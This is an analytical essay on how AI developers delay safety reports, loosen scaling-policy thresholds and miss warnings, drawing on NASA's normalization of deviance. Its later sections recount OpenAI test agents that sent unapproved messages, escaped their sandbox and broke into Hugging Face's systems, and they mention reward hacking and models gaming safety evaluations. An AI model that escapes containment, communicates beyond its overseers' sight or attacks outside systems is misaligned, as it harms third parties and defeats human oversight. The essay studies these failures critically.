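A system card is easier to postpone than a test because nothing visibly goes wrong if it is late. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and dated the system card 8 August, 87 days later. The model scored low in three of the four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed release at medium or below, so these results would not have blocked the launch, but the public could not check them until the card came out. In OpenAI's defence, the card mostly concerns the model's voice features, which the company had held back in May and by August was only beginning to offer to a small group of users.

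Other companies were late as well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one about six weeks later. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, because it did not consider it a frontier model.

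Google and OpenAI both based their explanations on how they labeled their releases. A company may have good reason to write less about a minor model or a limited trial. But many people could already use the "experimental" Gemini, so the label delayed the report while they were exposed to the model's risks. If a company must report on its major releases and also decides which releases count as major, it can relax the requirement without changing its wording.

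A late card does not prove that tests were late, since staff may have finished testing on time and still been writing the card. Outsiders don't know whether safety staff, lawyers or executives delayed these cards. The cases show that publishing late was common among leading companies in 2024 and 2025, but not that any company used another's lateness as an excuse or that safety staff had stopped thinking a card should accompany the model.

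Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so a developer that publishes late may now break the law as well as its own promise. There are some signs of better practice. METR dated its report on GPT-5.6 Sol 26 June 2026, and GPT-5.6 went live on 9 July, according to *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* (Callahan, 2026). Outsiders could therefore read at least one independent assessment 13 days before the general launch.

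Anthropic (2026) committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It did so because it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, after that model's system card.

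In July 2026, Anthropic also changed its policy so that a Risk Report can describe the company's position as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Staff no longer have to add recent changes at short notice, which should make the reports more careful but slightly less current. These examples come from two companies that already published detailed cards, so they are not enough to show that the industry became more punctual in 2026. That would require comparing the release date of every major model, including those from Google and xAI, with the date its card first appeared.

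### Anthropic's three late days

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline set by its policy. The company said that staff had used the extra days to improve the evaluations, and judged that the delay posed minimal risk. It did not say who had allowed the delay.

Anthropic's testers missed a deadline so that they could improve their work, whereas OpenAI's testers squeezed their work on GPT-4o to meet one. Anthropic broke a written rule and OpenAI apparently did not, but Anthropic's choice was probably better for safety. An auditor who checked only whether tests finished on time would have approved of OpenAI and criticised Anthropic.

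Anthropic then extended the interval to six months. The extra three months were about 30 times as long as the delay, far more than was needed to excuse the late tests. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had made teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It kept a separate rule requiring a new assessment whenever effective compute, roughly the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. The longer interval therefore mattered mainly for models that Anthropic kept improving after their initial training.

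This revision was open, but it still made the work less frequent, as Rasmussen would predict. His view of safety margins also partly supports the change, since a demanding schedule that staff can meet only by rushing may protect people less than a looser one they can meet properly.

Anthropic reported other shortfalls at the same time. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This was probably more serious than the delay, because a model can look less capable than it is without these techniques. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low and began to track such gaps systematically.

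One way to judge the longer interval is to check whether the evaluations that followed used the techniques missing in 2024. If they did, Anthropic got better tests in exchange for less frequent ones, but if they didn't, the change only reduced the amount of testing.

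## How thresholds and safety commitments are rewritten

Anthropic doubled the interval between its evaluations by changing a written rule, so anyone can compare the old and new versions. A company can also loosen a threshold without changing its wording.

Suppose the fictional company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 60 on the automated biology test. The company could raise the number to 70, which changes the text. It could keep the number but count only scores achieved without internet access, which changes the interpretation. Or it could decide not to accept a high score as proof until a laboratory study confirms it, which changes the evidence needed. Someone who compares the old and new versions of the framework would notice only the new number.

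Changes to the required evidence are often changes to the burden of proof. Doubt leads to stronger safeguards if staff must show that a model is safely below a threshold, but to release if they must show that it is above.

### Anthropic's policy up to May 2025

Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are unusually easy to track because the company keeps old versions online and logs its revisions. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, so company leaders are responsible for each revision, whatever safety staff advised.

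The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it admitted four shortfalls. It had run evaluations late and left out some test techniques. Staff had also replaced the tasks used to test models' autonomy, although an ambiguous clause may have required a policy update first. In one area, they had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin that the policy required between the model and the threshold. Anthropic changed or clarified the rule in every case except the missing techniques. It dropped the sixfold margin because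 nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. That was a fair reason to drop the number, but Anthropic replaced it with only informal estimates.

Version 2.0 also loosened the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. Under the first version, a model with this ability would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that the ability, at the level it had originally set, did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that triggers more testing. It also added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research, and required staff to write reports on each model's abilities and safeguards.

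The rules on evidence became looser in one way and stricter in another. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, so it could no longer fail a test it had publicly chosen. But staff now had to argue that a model was far enough below every threshold, and if they could not do so for a given threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it.

In version 2.1, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

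Six weeks later, version 2.2 narrowed the security requirements of ASL-3, the level meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the requirements. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covered, while a footnote contained the exclusion.

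Anthropic's reason was that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards is more likely to lead to this than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. But one employee who posted the weights online could give everyone an unguarded model, so the small number of such employees is less reassuring than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect that same month. The timing raises the suspicion that it could not meet the wider requirement, but the changelog contains no evidence of this.

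### What version 3.0 replaced

The February 2026 rewrite made much larger changes. The table compares the last version before it with version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still the published policy in November.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we would strongly consider pausing", with a firmer promise if Anthropic is clearly ahead |
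| Security once AI greatly speeds up AI research | "At minimum, the ASL-4 Security Standard" | Company plan: "moonshot R&D for security". Recommendation to the industry: security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| The next safety level | "We plan to add more information about what those entail" | "a specific list of controls is overly rigid" |

Under the old wording on pausing, if Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready, it would stop training any model at least as capable, with one exception concerning careless competitors. In the worst case it would withdraw the existing model from use or delete its weights, though it thought temporary measures would nearly always make that unnecessary.

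Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs.

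Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and the one where a promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice. The burden of proof has also moved. Under version 2.2, Anthropic normally had to pause unless it could show that its security was sufficient. Under version 3.4, it does not have to delay unless it has clear evidence about its competitors, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

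Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on safety and the political mood had shifted towards competition. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone.

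As an example of the third, Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which considers its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible". But Anthropic itself recommends roughly SL4 for the threshold in the table. SL4 may be achievable even if SL5 isn't, so the example supports the rewrite less well than it first seems.

Anthropic never defined ASL-4 in detail. It says it could have defined the higher levels in ways that made them easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That is reasonable, since a weak ASL-4 would have been a commitment in name only. But by leaving the level undefined, Anthropic also avoided having a specific ASL-4 standard that it could fail.

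Version 3.0 added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic grades itself. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it failed to achieve it. It has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, almost three months ahead of the target date. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty programme could find together.

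Later revisions also strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's oversight trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction, but it also required the full report to go to only 200 or more staff, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic made the second change because it wanted to restrict very sensitive information as the company grew.

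One threshold became harder to cross in one respect and easier in another, so the revision is difficult to classify as tightening or loosening. In version 3.0, the threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make biological or chemical weapons with consequences "far beyond" those of COVID-19. Version 3.3 requires a model that can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is a higher bar than significant help, but the weapon only has to be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

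### A threshold revised as Anthropic approached it

The threshold for automated AI research changed the most. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two levels, and a model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this level, but admitted that the judgement was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the level.

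One way to reach the remaining threshold now requires models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, a far higher bar than replacing one junior researcher. However, a recommendation in Version 3.0 now serves part of the old, lower level's purpose. That level would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with models that pursue their own goals. Version 3.0 recommends making a similar argument as soon as sabotage by a model is plausible, which could be earlier. Anthropic expects to follow this recommendation but does not guarantee it.

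The other route is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic measures progress by how many times effective compute multiplies, so two years of progress in one year means squaring the yearly figure. In version 2.2, it estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, the product of 4.2 times more computing power, 2.8 times better algorithms and 3 times better post-training methods. The threshold was therefore 35², or roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year.

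By version 3.4, Anthropic had replaced that fixed baseline with two others: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended pace it had seen without such help. If the fastest pace were 50-fold a year, for example, the threshold would be 2,500-fold, or about 2.2 years of progress at the earlier baseline pace. The threshold might therefore change only modestly, but outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's estimate of the pace it would expect without significant AI help.

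Anthropic also clarified in version 3.4 that AI could be speeding up research dramatically without crossing the threshold. The threshold would not apply if progress stayed constant with AI tools but would have slowed sharply without them. Anthropic wanted to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and a constant pace might just continue. This is a sensible definition of that danger, but it leaves out a company that depends on AI for most of its research and whose progress is not accelerating.

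These revisions came as Anthropic was approaching the threshold, an acceleration factor of two. Its August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration below that level. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated that the figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

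With a figure that close to the threshold, the answer depends on how the policy treats doubt. Under version 2.2, staff had to show that a model was comfortably below a threshold, which would have been hard to do with a figure of 1.97. Version 3.4 counts the threshold as met only "if we determine" that it is. This change in the burden of proof may have mattered more than the text about a doubling, which attracts more attention.

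On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, without waiting for proof. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers expected as well as observed progress. Zinner points out that benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them acts late. Anthropic had already acknowledged that it had noticed one earlier acceleration only afterwards.

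On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco reported it as a pause in general releases, but the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) concerns training.

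Anthropic's weakened policy probably did not require the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues for slowing AI development but not stopping it, describes American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. That is hardly the clear lead that would trigger the first promise. The delay shows that a company can slow down alone for a short time, which Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 might lead a reader to doubt. But a six-week delay is much easier to accept than a pause with no end date, and outsiders had no rule they could have used to demand it.

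### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's dispute with its critics in February 2026 was about interpretation. It had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first of its models that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied its cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out another set of safeguards its framework required. These protect against a model that deceives its developers or works against them. The group argued that OpenAI had also broken California law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, as Fortune reported at the time.

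OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have followed its framework or changed it before the release.

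OpenAI's staff may have intended its reading all along. The two conditions make sense together because misalignment is more dangerous in a model that can act alone for a long time. But the dispute was also about evidence, since OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. In the same release, it treated uncertainty about cybersecurity as a reason to apply safeguards but accepted indirect evidence about autonomy as a reason not to, which made it easier to launch the model.

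OpenAI made this choice openly and involved its safety committee, and one disputed reading does not amount to drift. It would start to look like normalization of deviance if staff applied the same reading to later models, citing GPT-5.3-Codex as precedent, without testing whether those models had become more autonomous. Mulloy's claim that the Challenger teleconference broke no launch rule also depended on the same judgement the rule was meant to check.

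Any company that writes its own rules can interpret unclear passages in its own favor. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the text in the next update. This is practical, but it lets the people who want to proceed decide what the unclear passage meant. A company could remove much of the temptation to choose a lenient reading by applying the stricter one until it had published the clarification.

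### What happens when competitors are less careful

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI kept the framework in May 2026, so the clause presumably still stands.

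The clause has a plausible justification, since refusing people dangerous help may prevent little harm if they can already get it from a competitor's model. But it replaces a fixed baseline with a moving one. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 100 on some scale and a careless rival's rate 50. OpenAI could cut its own to 51 and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival then fell to 30, OpenAI could go to 31. The requirement to avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but the increase from each cut might look too small to matter, particularly if OpenAI measured it from the level of risk after the previous cut.

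Anthropic had a similar exception before the rewrite. A footnote in version 2.2 let it lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026, Anthropic changed the general rule instead of relying on this footnote. It wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

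Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision of its framework was similarly mixed. The company added recommended security levels for each of its critical capability levels and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. But it also presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. All three companies therefore allow that competitors' conduct may affect their own safeguards, and OpenAI sets the clearest conditions for lowering them.

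Each of these companies has a reason to want a law that binds its competitors too. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Amodei wants the government to block new models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. These proposals resemble the promise to pause that Anthropic gave up in February. They are consistent with its argument that the promise makes sense only if everyone has to keep it, though supporting a law requires much less sacrifice from a company than keeping the promise on its own.

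### Repair or retreat

A critic could see a steady retreat in the changes to Anthropic's policy since its first version. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin; in March 2025, the deadline for defining the next level; in May 2025, protection against sophisticated insiders; and in 2026, the general promise to pause training. It explained each change, but each removed a requirement that might have slowed it down or cost it money. Barkett and colleagues cite revised policies as part of their evidence that standards in the industry are slipping.

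Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But Karnofsky accepted that many people had understood the policy as a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

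The text of version 2.2 partly supports this defence, since its footnote about competitors was public. A commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that other Anthropic employees had never, in private conversations, described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and had said at most that it would change as the company learned more. The commenter did not object to Karnofsky's own earlier statements, which had mentioned such an exception. If the commenter is right, people who read the footnote and people who talked to staff would have come away with different ideas of what Anthropic had promised.

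Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change for about a year, so a senior employee was probably already arguing for a different approach when Anthropic published version 2.2, with its firm language about pausing. This was not improper, because a rule stays in force until someone changes it. But outsiders who relied on the promise could not know how much support it still had inside the company.

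The strongest part of the defence is that the early policy was badly designed. Anthropic wrote it when its models were little more than chatbots, and some of its requirements, such as the sixfold margin, depended on measurements that nobody could make. The policy still achieved some of its aims. Anthropic says the policy pushed staff to build better filters against biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. GovAI says these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The design flaws can justify a rewrite, but not every choice in it. Anthropic could have replaced the unclear thresholds and kept a firm promise to pause below some minimum level of security.

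The charge of steady weakening also omits that Anthropic added thresholds as well as removing them, and that its current policy requires far more public explanation than the first one did. But more reporting does not directly make up for a weaker promise to stop, because Anthropic can disclose a high danger in a Risk Report and still decide to go ahead. The fairest description is probably that Anthropic moved from rules about its actions to rules about disclosure.

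### Whether an announced rewrite can be normalization of deviance

Openly announcing a revision doesn't rule out normalization of deviance. Version 3.0 can at first look like norm drift instead, because Anthropic described the old standard when it replaced it. But NASA's acceptance of O-ring damage was not secret within the agency either. It became normalization because later reviewers cited the earlier acceptance and stopped asking whether the joint met its original requirement. A more useful test is which baseline the people making a revision compare it with.

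By this test, version 3.0 is a poor candidate for normalization of deviance. Anthropic reviewed its reasons for writing the 2023 policy and assessed which had worked. Critics could see the whole change, and some argued against it. The smaller revisions are better candidates. Anthropic called the exclusion of more insiders "minor" and compared it with the previous wording, which already excluded some. It described version 3.1 as mostly clarification, while acknowledging some substantive changes to the research threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes to the policy since the previous report, including two revised thresholds. The list is useful, but a reader who saw only such lists would never see the total change since 2023.

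Rewriting a commitment also changes what later counts as a departure from it. An Anthropic employee who joined in March 2026 can continue training a model in a close race without breaking the current policy, although version 2.2 might have required a pause. After a few years, the new rule will seem natural to most of the staff. That makes the next loosening look smaller than it would have in 2023, though it isn't normalization in itself.

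The next revision of the research threshold could provide better evidence. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, Anthropic warned investors in early November that it might rewrite the policy. It has since declared the threshold met. If it now raises the threshold because its current models have caused no harm, it will be repeating NASA's reasoning after the first scorched O-rings, even if it announces the change openly. If it instead bases the change on new, published measurements showing that the old threshold was in the wrong place, outsiders will be able to check them.

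## How warnings fail to stop work

A company with a strict rule about when to stop work can still carry on if the people who could stop it never learn that something has gone wrong. Vaughan found this at NASA and called it structural secrecy. Specialists each see part of a problem, and managers read short summaries of what the specialists saw.

### How a warning loses its meaning

Usually one group notices something odd while doing its own work and describes it in its usual terms. A network engineer might log unusual traffic, while a model tester who saw the same event might report that a model had disobeyed its instructions. The description determines who hears about the event and how urgently they treat it. The group's manager then condenses the report for the next level up, and tends to keep the conclusion and cut the doubts. By the time the report reaches someone who could stop the work,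 it may be a single line saying that staff have looked into the matter, which is true but omits the facts the reader would need to disagree.

NASA had already accepted some erosion before flight 51-C, so reviewers passed the new damage up as another case of a known problem. Thiokol's warning about low temperature dropped out along the way and was missing from the chart shown at the top review, so the officials there did not consider it.

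Small losses at each level of reporting add up. If each of four levels has an 80 per cent chance of passing on the key fact, it reaches the top only 41 per cent of the time (0.8^4). If everyone takes more care and the chance at each level rises to 90 per cent, the fact still gets through only 66 per cent of the time. A single report sent directly from the first level to the top would do better, even with the original 80 per cent chance of getting through. But senior managers can read only so many direct reports before they start skimming those too.

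### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability communicated without permission, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published two accounts of its own part in the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The table shows who knew what.

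| Date | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent exchanging unapproved messages, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Security responders and on-call staff | Traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Found a serious compromise of an internal service, took it offline and fixed the faults they had found |
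| 7 July | OpenAI has not said who approved it | Resumed the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed an attack; OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July | Security responders | Investigated a new alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Security responders | Connected OpenAI's agents to the attack |

A team saw the behaviour in late May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom, if anyone, the team told. The team may have reported the behaviour to someone who did nothing, or it may have thought the matter too minor to report.

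The decision on 27 June is harder to attribute to ignorance. Responders had worked out that agents in the test were using an unapproved channel to exchange messages, and on-call staff still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI's technical report does not include their reasons. A plausible one is that a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, so the alert seemed explained once they had found its source. But they still needed to know whether the agents were staying within the test's limits, and the messages were a sign that the agents weren't.

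On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline that day and reported a flaw to the software's maker the next. The leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the agents' messages or why they mattered, although one team had seen such messages in May and responders had seen them again eight days earlier.

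The tests resumed on 7 July, after staff had fixed the faults they knew about. Those fixes were a weaker reason to restart than they would have been if a careless outsider had caused the problem, because the models being tested had found the faults themselves and might find others. OpenAI accepts that its staff had not yet understood what the earlier behaviour meant for containing the models. The escape that led to Hugging Face began on 8 July.

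The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers who were running the test. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, and they did not study the decisions in May and June.

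Structural secrecy explains much of this. One group saw a model behaving oddly, another saw network activity with a known source, and a third saw a compromised service. OpenAI later wrote that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". At NASA, however, a shortened version of the warning did go up through every level, while nothing in the published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI passed the May observation up at all. The reorganisation of OpenAI's safety work can't be the reason, since reports date it to the end of July.

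### A warning that did reach the top

Another warning reached top executives months before the break-in. In emails viewed by *The New York Times*, two employees told them they were worried about how poorly the company was monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, Business Standard, 2026, carrying the *Times* report).

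This was production pressure from company leaders. The people who were worried had warned them in writing, so structural secrecy is no excuse. In this respect, the case resembles the private discussion at Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch. If the newspaper describes the emails accurately, the executives deliberately accepted a risk, though they may have thought it was small.

A Chinese summary of the same report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), gives more detail from both employees and the company. Employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every safety report seriously and had channels for raising concerns, but recognised it needed to improve faster.

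It is not clear that the same pressure led to the quick restart on 7 July. GPT-5.6 did go on general release two days later, and a version of it, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models involved in the break-in. But the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch date. The emails also predate the restart by months and concern monitoring in general, so they show what executives thought about the balance between speed and caution, but not why anyone restarted this test.

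### Why companies test with safeguards off

OpenAI deliberately had the tests run without some of the safeguards it uses on its public products. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but a filter blocks it on 50 of those 60. Testers who left the filter on would record a score of 10 and might conclude that the model needed little protection. Someone who got around the filter, or stole the model, could use it to complete all 60. Testers have to measure what the model can do without safeguards to find out how strong the safeguards need to be.

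Anthropic has done the same. In July, it said its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests while running without the safety monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests or answers, often so the company can block them.

The reason for this practice is good, but it justifies removing only the safeguards that would change the score. A filter that blocks an answer changes the score, but a monitor that alerts a person generally doesn't, at least until the person steps in. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It used them on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests.

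OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitors before making this estimate. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. They received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue.

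OpenAI also ran a new test of how often models attack infrastructure outside their task. The instructions and supporting software it uses for the public ChatGPT could make such attacks over 100 times less likely. It would be worth measuring whether these protections also lower a model's score on legitimate hacking tasks. If they barely lower it, there is little reason to leave them out.

Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that running models with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but did not name any. Chan also argued that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. This is a fair worry about system cards, because learning how a model behaves with its safeguards on tells a reader little about how it behaves when staff run it internally without them.

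Testing without safeguards was OpenAI's normal method, and the company could give a reason for it, so it was not a departure from a standard. The evidence also doesn't show anyone loosening the method over time. Testing without monitors carried little risk when models could not get out of a test environment, but the models became more capable and the method stayed much the same. OpenAI wrote that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". A standard can therefore become inadequate even if no one relaxes it.

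### Poor security or an unavoidable accident

Many security specialists saw the break-in as a failure to take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) largely agree in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, and argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. They think more capable agents will need better controls, so they don't consider the problem solved. They also admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

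There is other evidence that security was poor from the start. Independent researchers told *The New York Times* that they had found bugs exposing OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their reports, so the weakness extended beyond the testing of models. Poor initial security is a simpler explanation than gradual decline, which would require the company to have adopted precautions and then drifted away from them. But it does not explain why people who had noticed the agents' behaviour let the work go on. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that better tools are not enough, and call for organisational standards to make sure companies use them.

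The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) bases its explanation on Perrow's argument that some technologies are so complicated that even flawless management cannot prevent every accident. On this view, people should expect such incidents and even welcome them as lessons while the damage is small. The article compares the break-in to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet in 1988 and led to the founding of the first computer security emergency response team.

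The break-in involved an unusual combination of events. OpenAI lists unexpected cooperation between agents and previously unknown flaws in supporting software, and no designer could have foreseen every way these might interact. But in Perrow's theory, the most dangerous systems are also tightly coupled, which means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests at any point over six weeks, and the main consequence would have been a delay. The article appeared on 17 August, nine days before OpenAI published its account of what staff had seen in May and June. That account makes the accident look much less inevitable.

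David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company relies on trial and error. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as OpenAI's systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. If Robinson is right, these failures are predictable, but company leaders could make them rarer by choosing a different method.

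### Did anyone accept the behaviour as normal?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The on-call staff on 27 June had seen the agents' messages and judged that they did not justify stopping. The leaders who handled the compromise on 5 July missed the significance of the messages because nobody had told them. OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings and in how it responded to them.

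The decision to carry on, made on 27 June, is the closest thing to normalization of deviance in the public evidence, but it is only a first exception, like the fictional waiver in March. If staff had closed a later alert because "we saw this in June and it was fine", they would have repeated NASA's reasoning about erosion. No published document shows that they did.

Normalization may have begun earlier, with ordinary reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI describes this as a long-standing problem found in all current leading models. Most cases are simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer online. People who constantly see models cheat in small ways could easily take a stranger kind of cheating for more of the same, much as NASA's reviewers did with the damage on 51-C. The behaviour in May and June had also done no visible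 harm, the sort of outcome that reassured participants in the near-miss experiments. This is probably the strongest argument that normalization occurred at OpenAI, but it rests on a guess about what the on-call staff were thinking.

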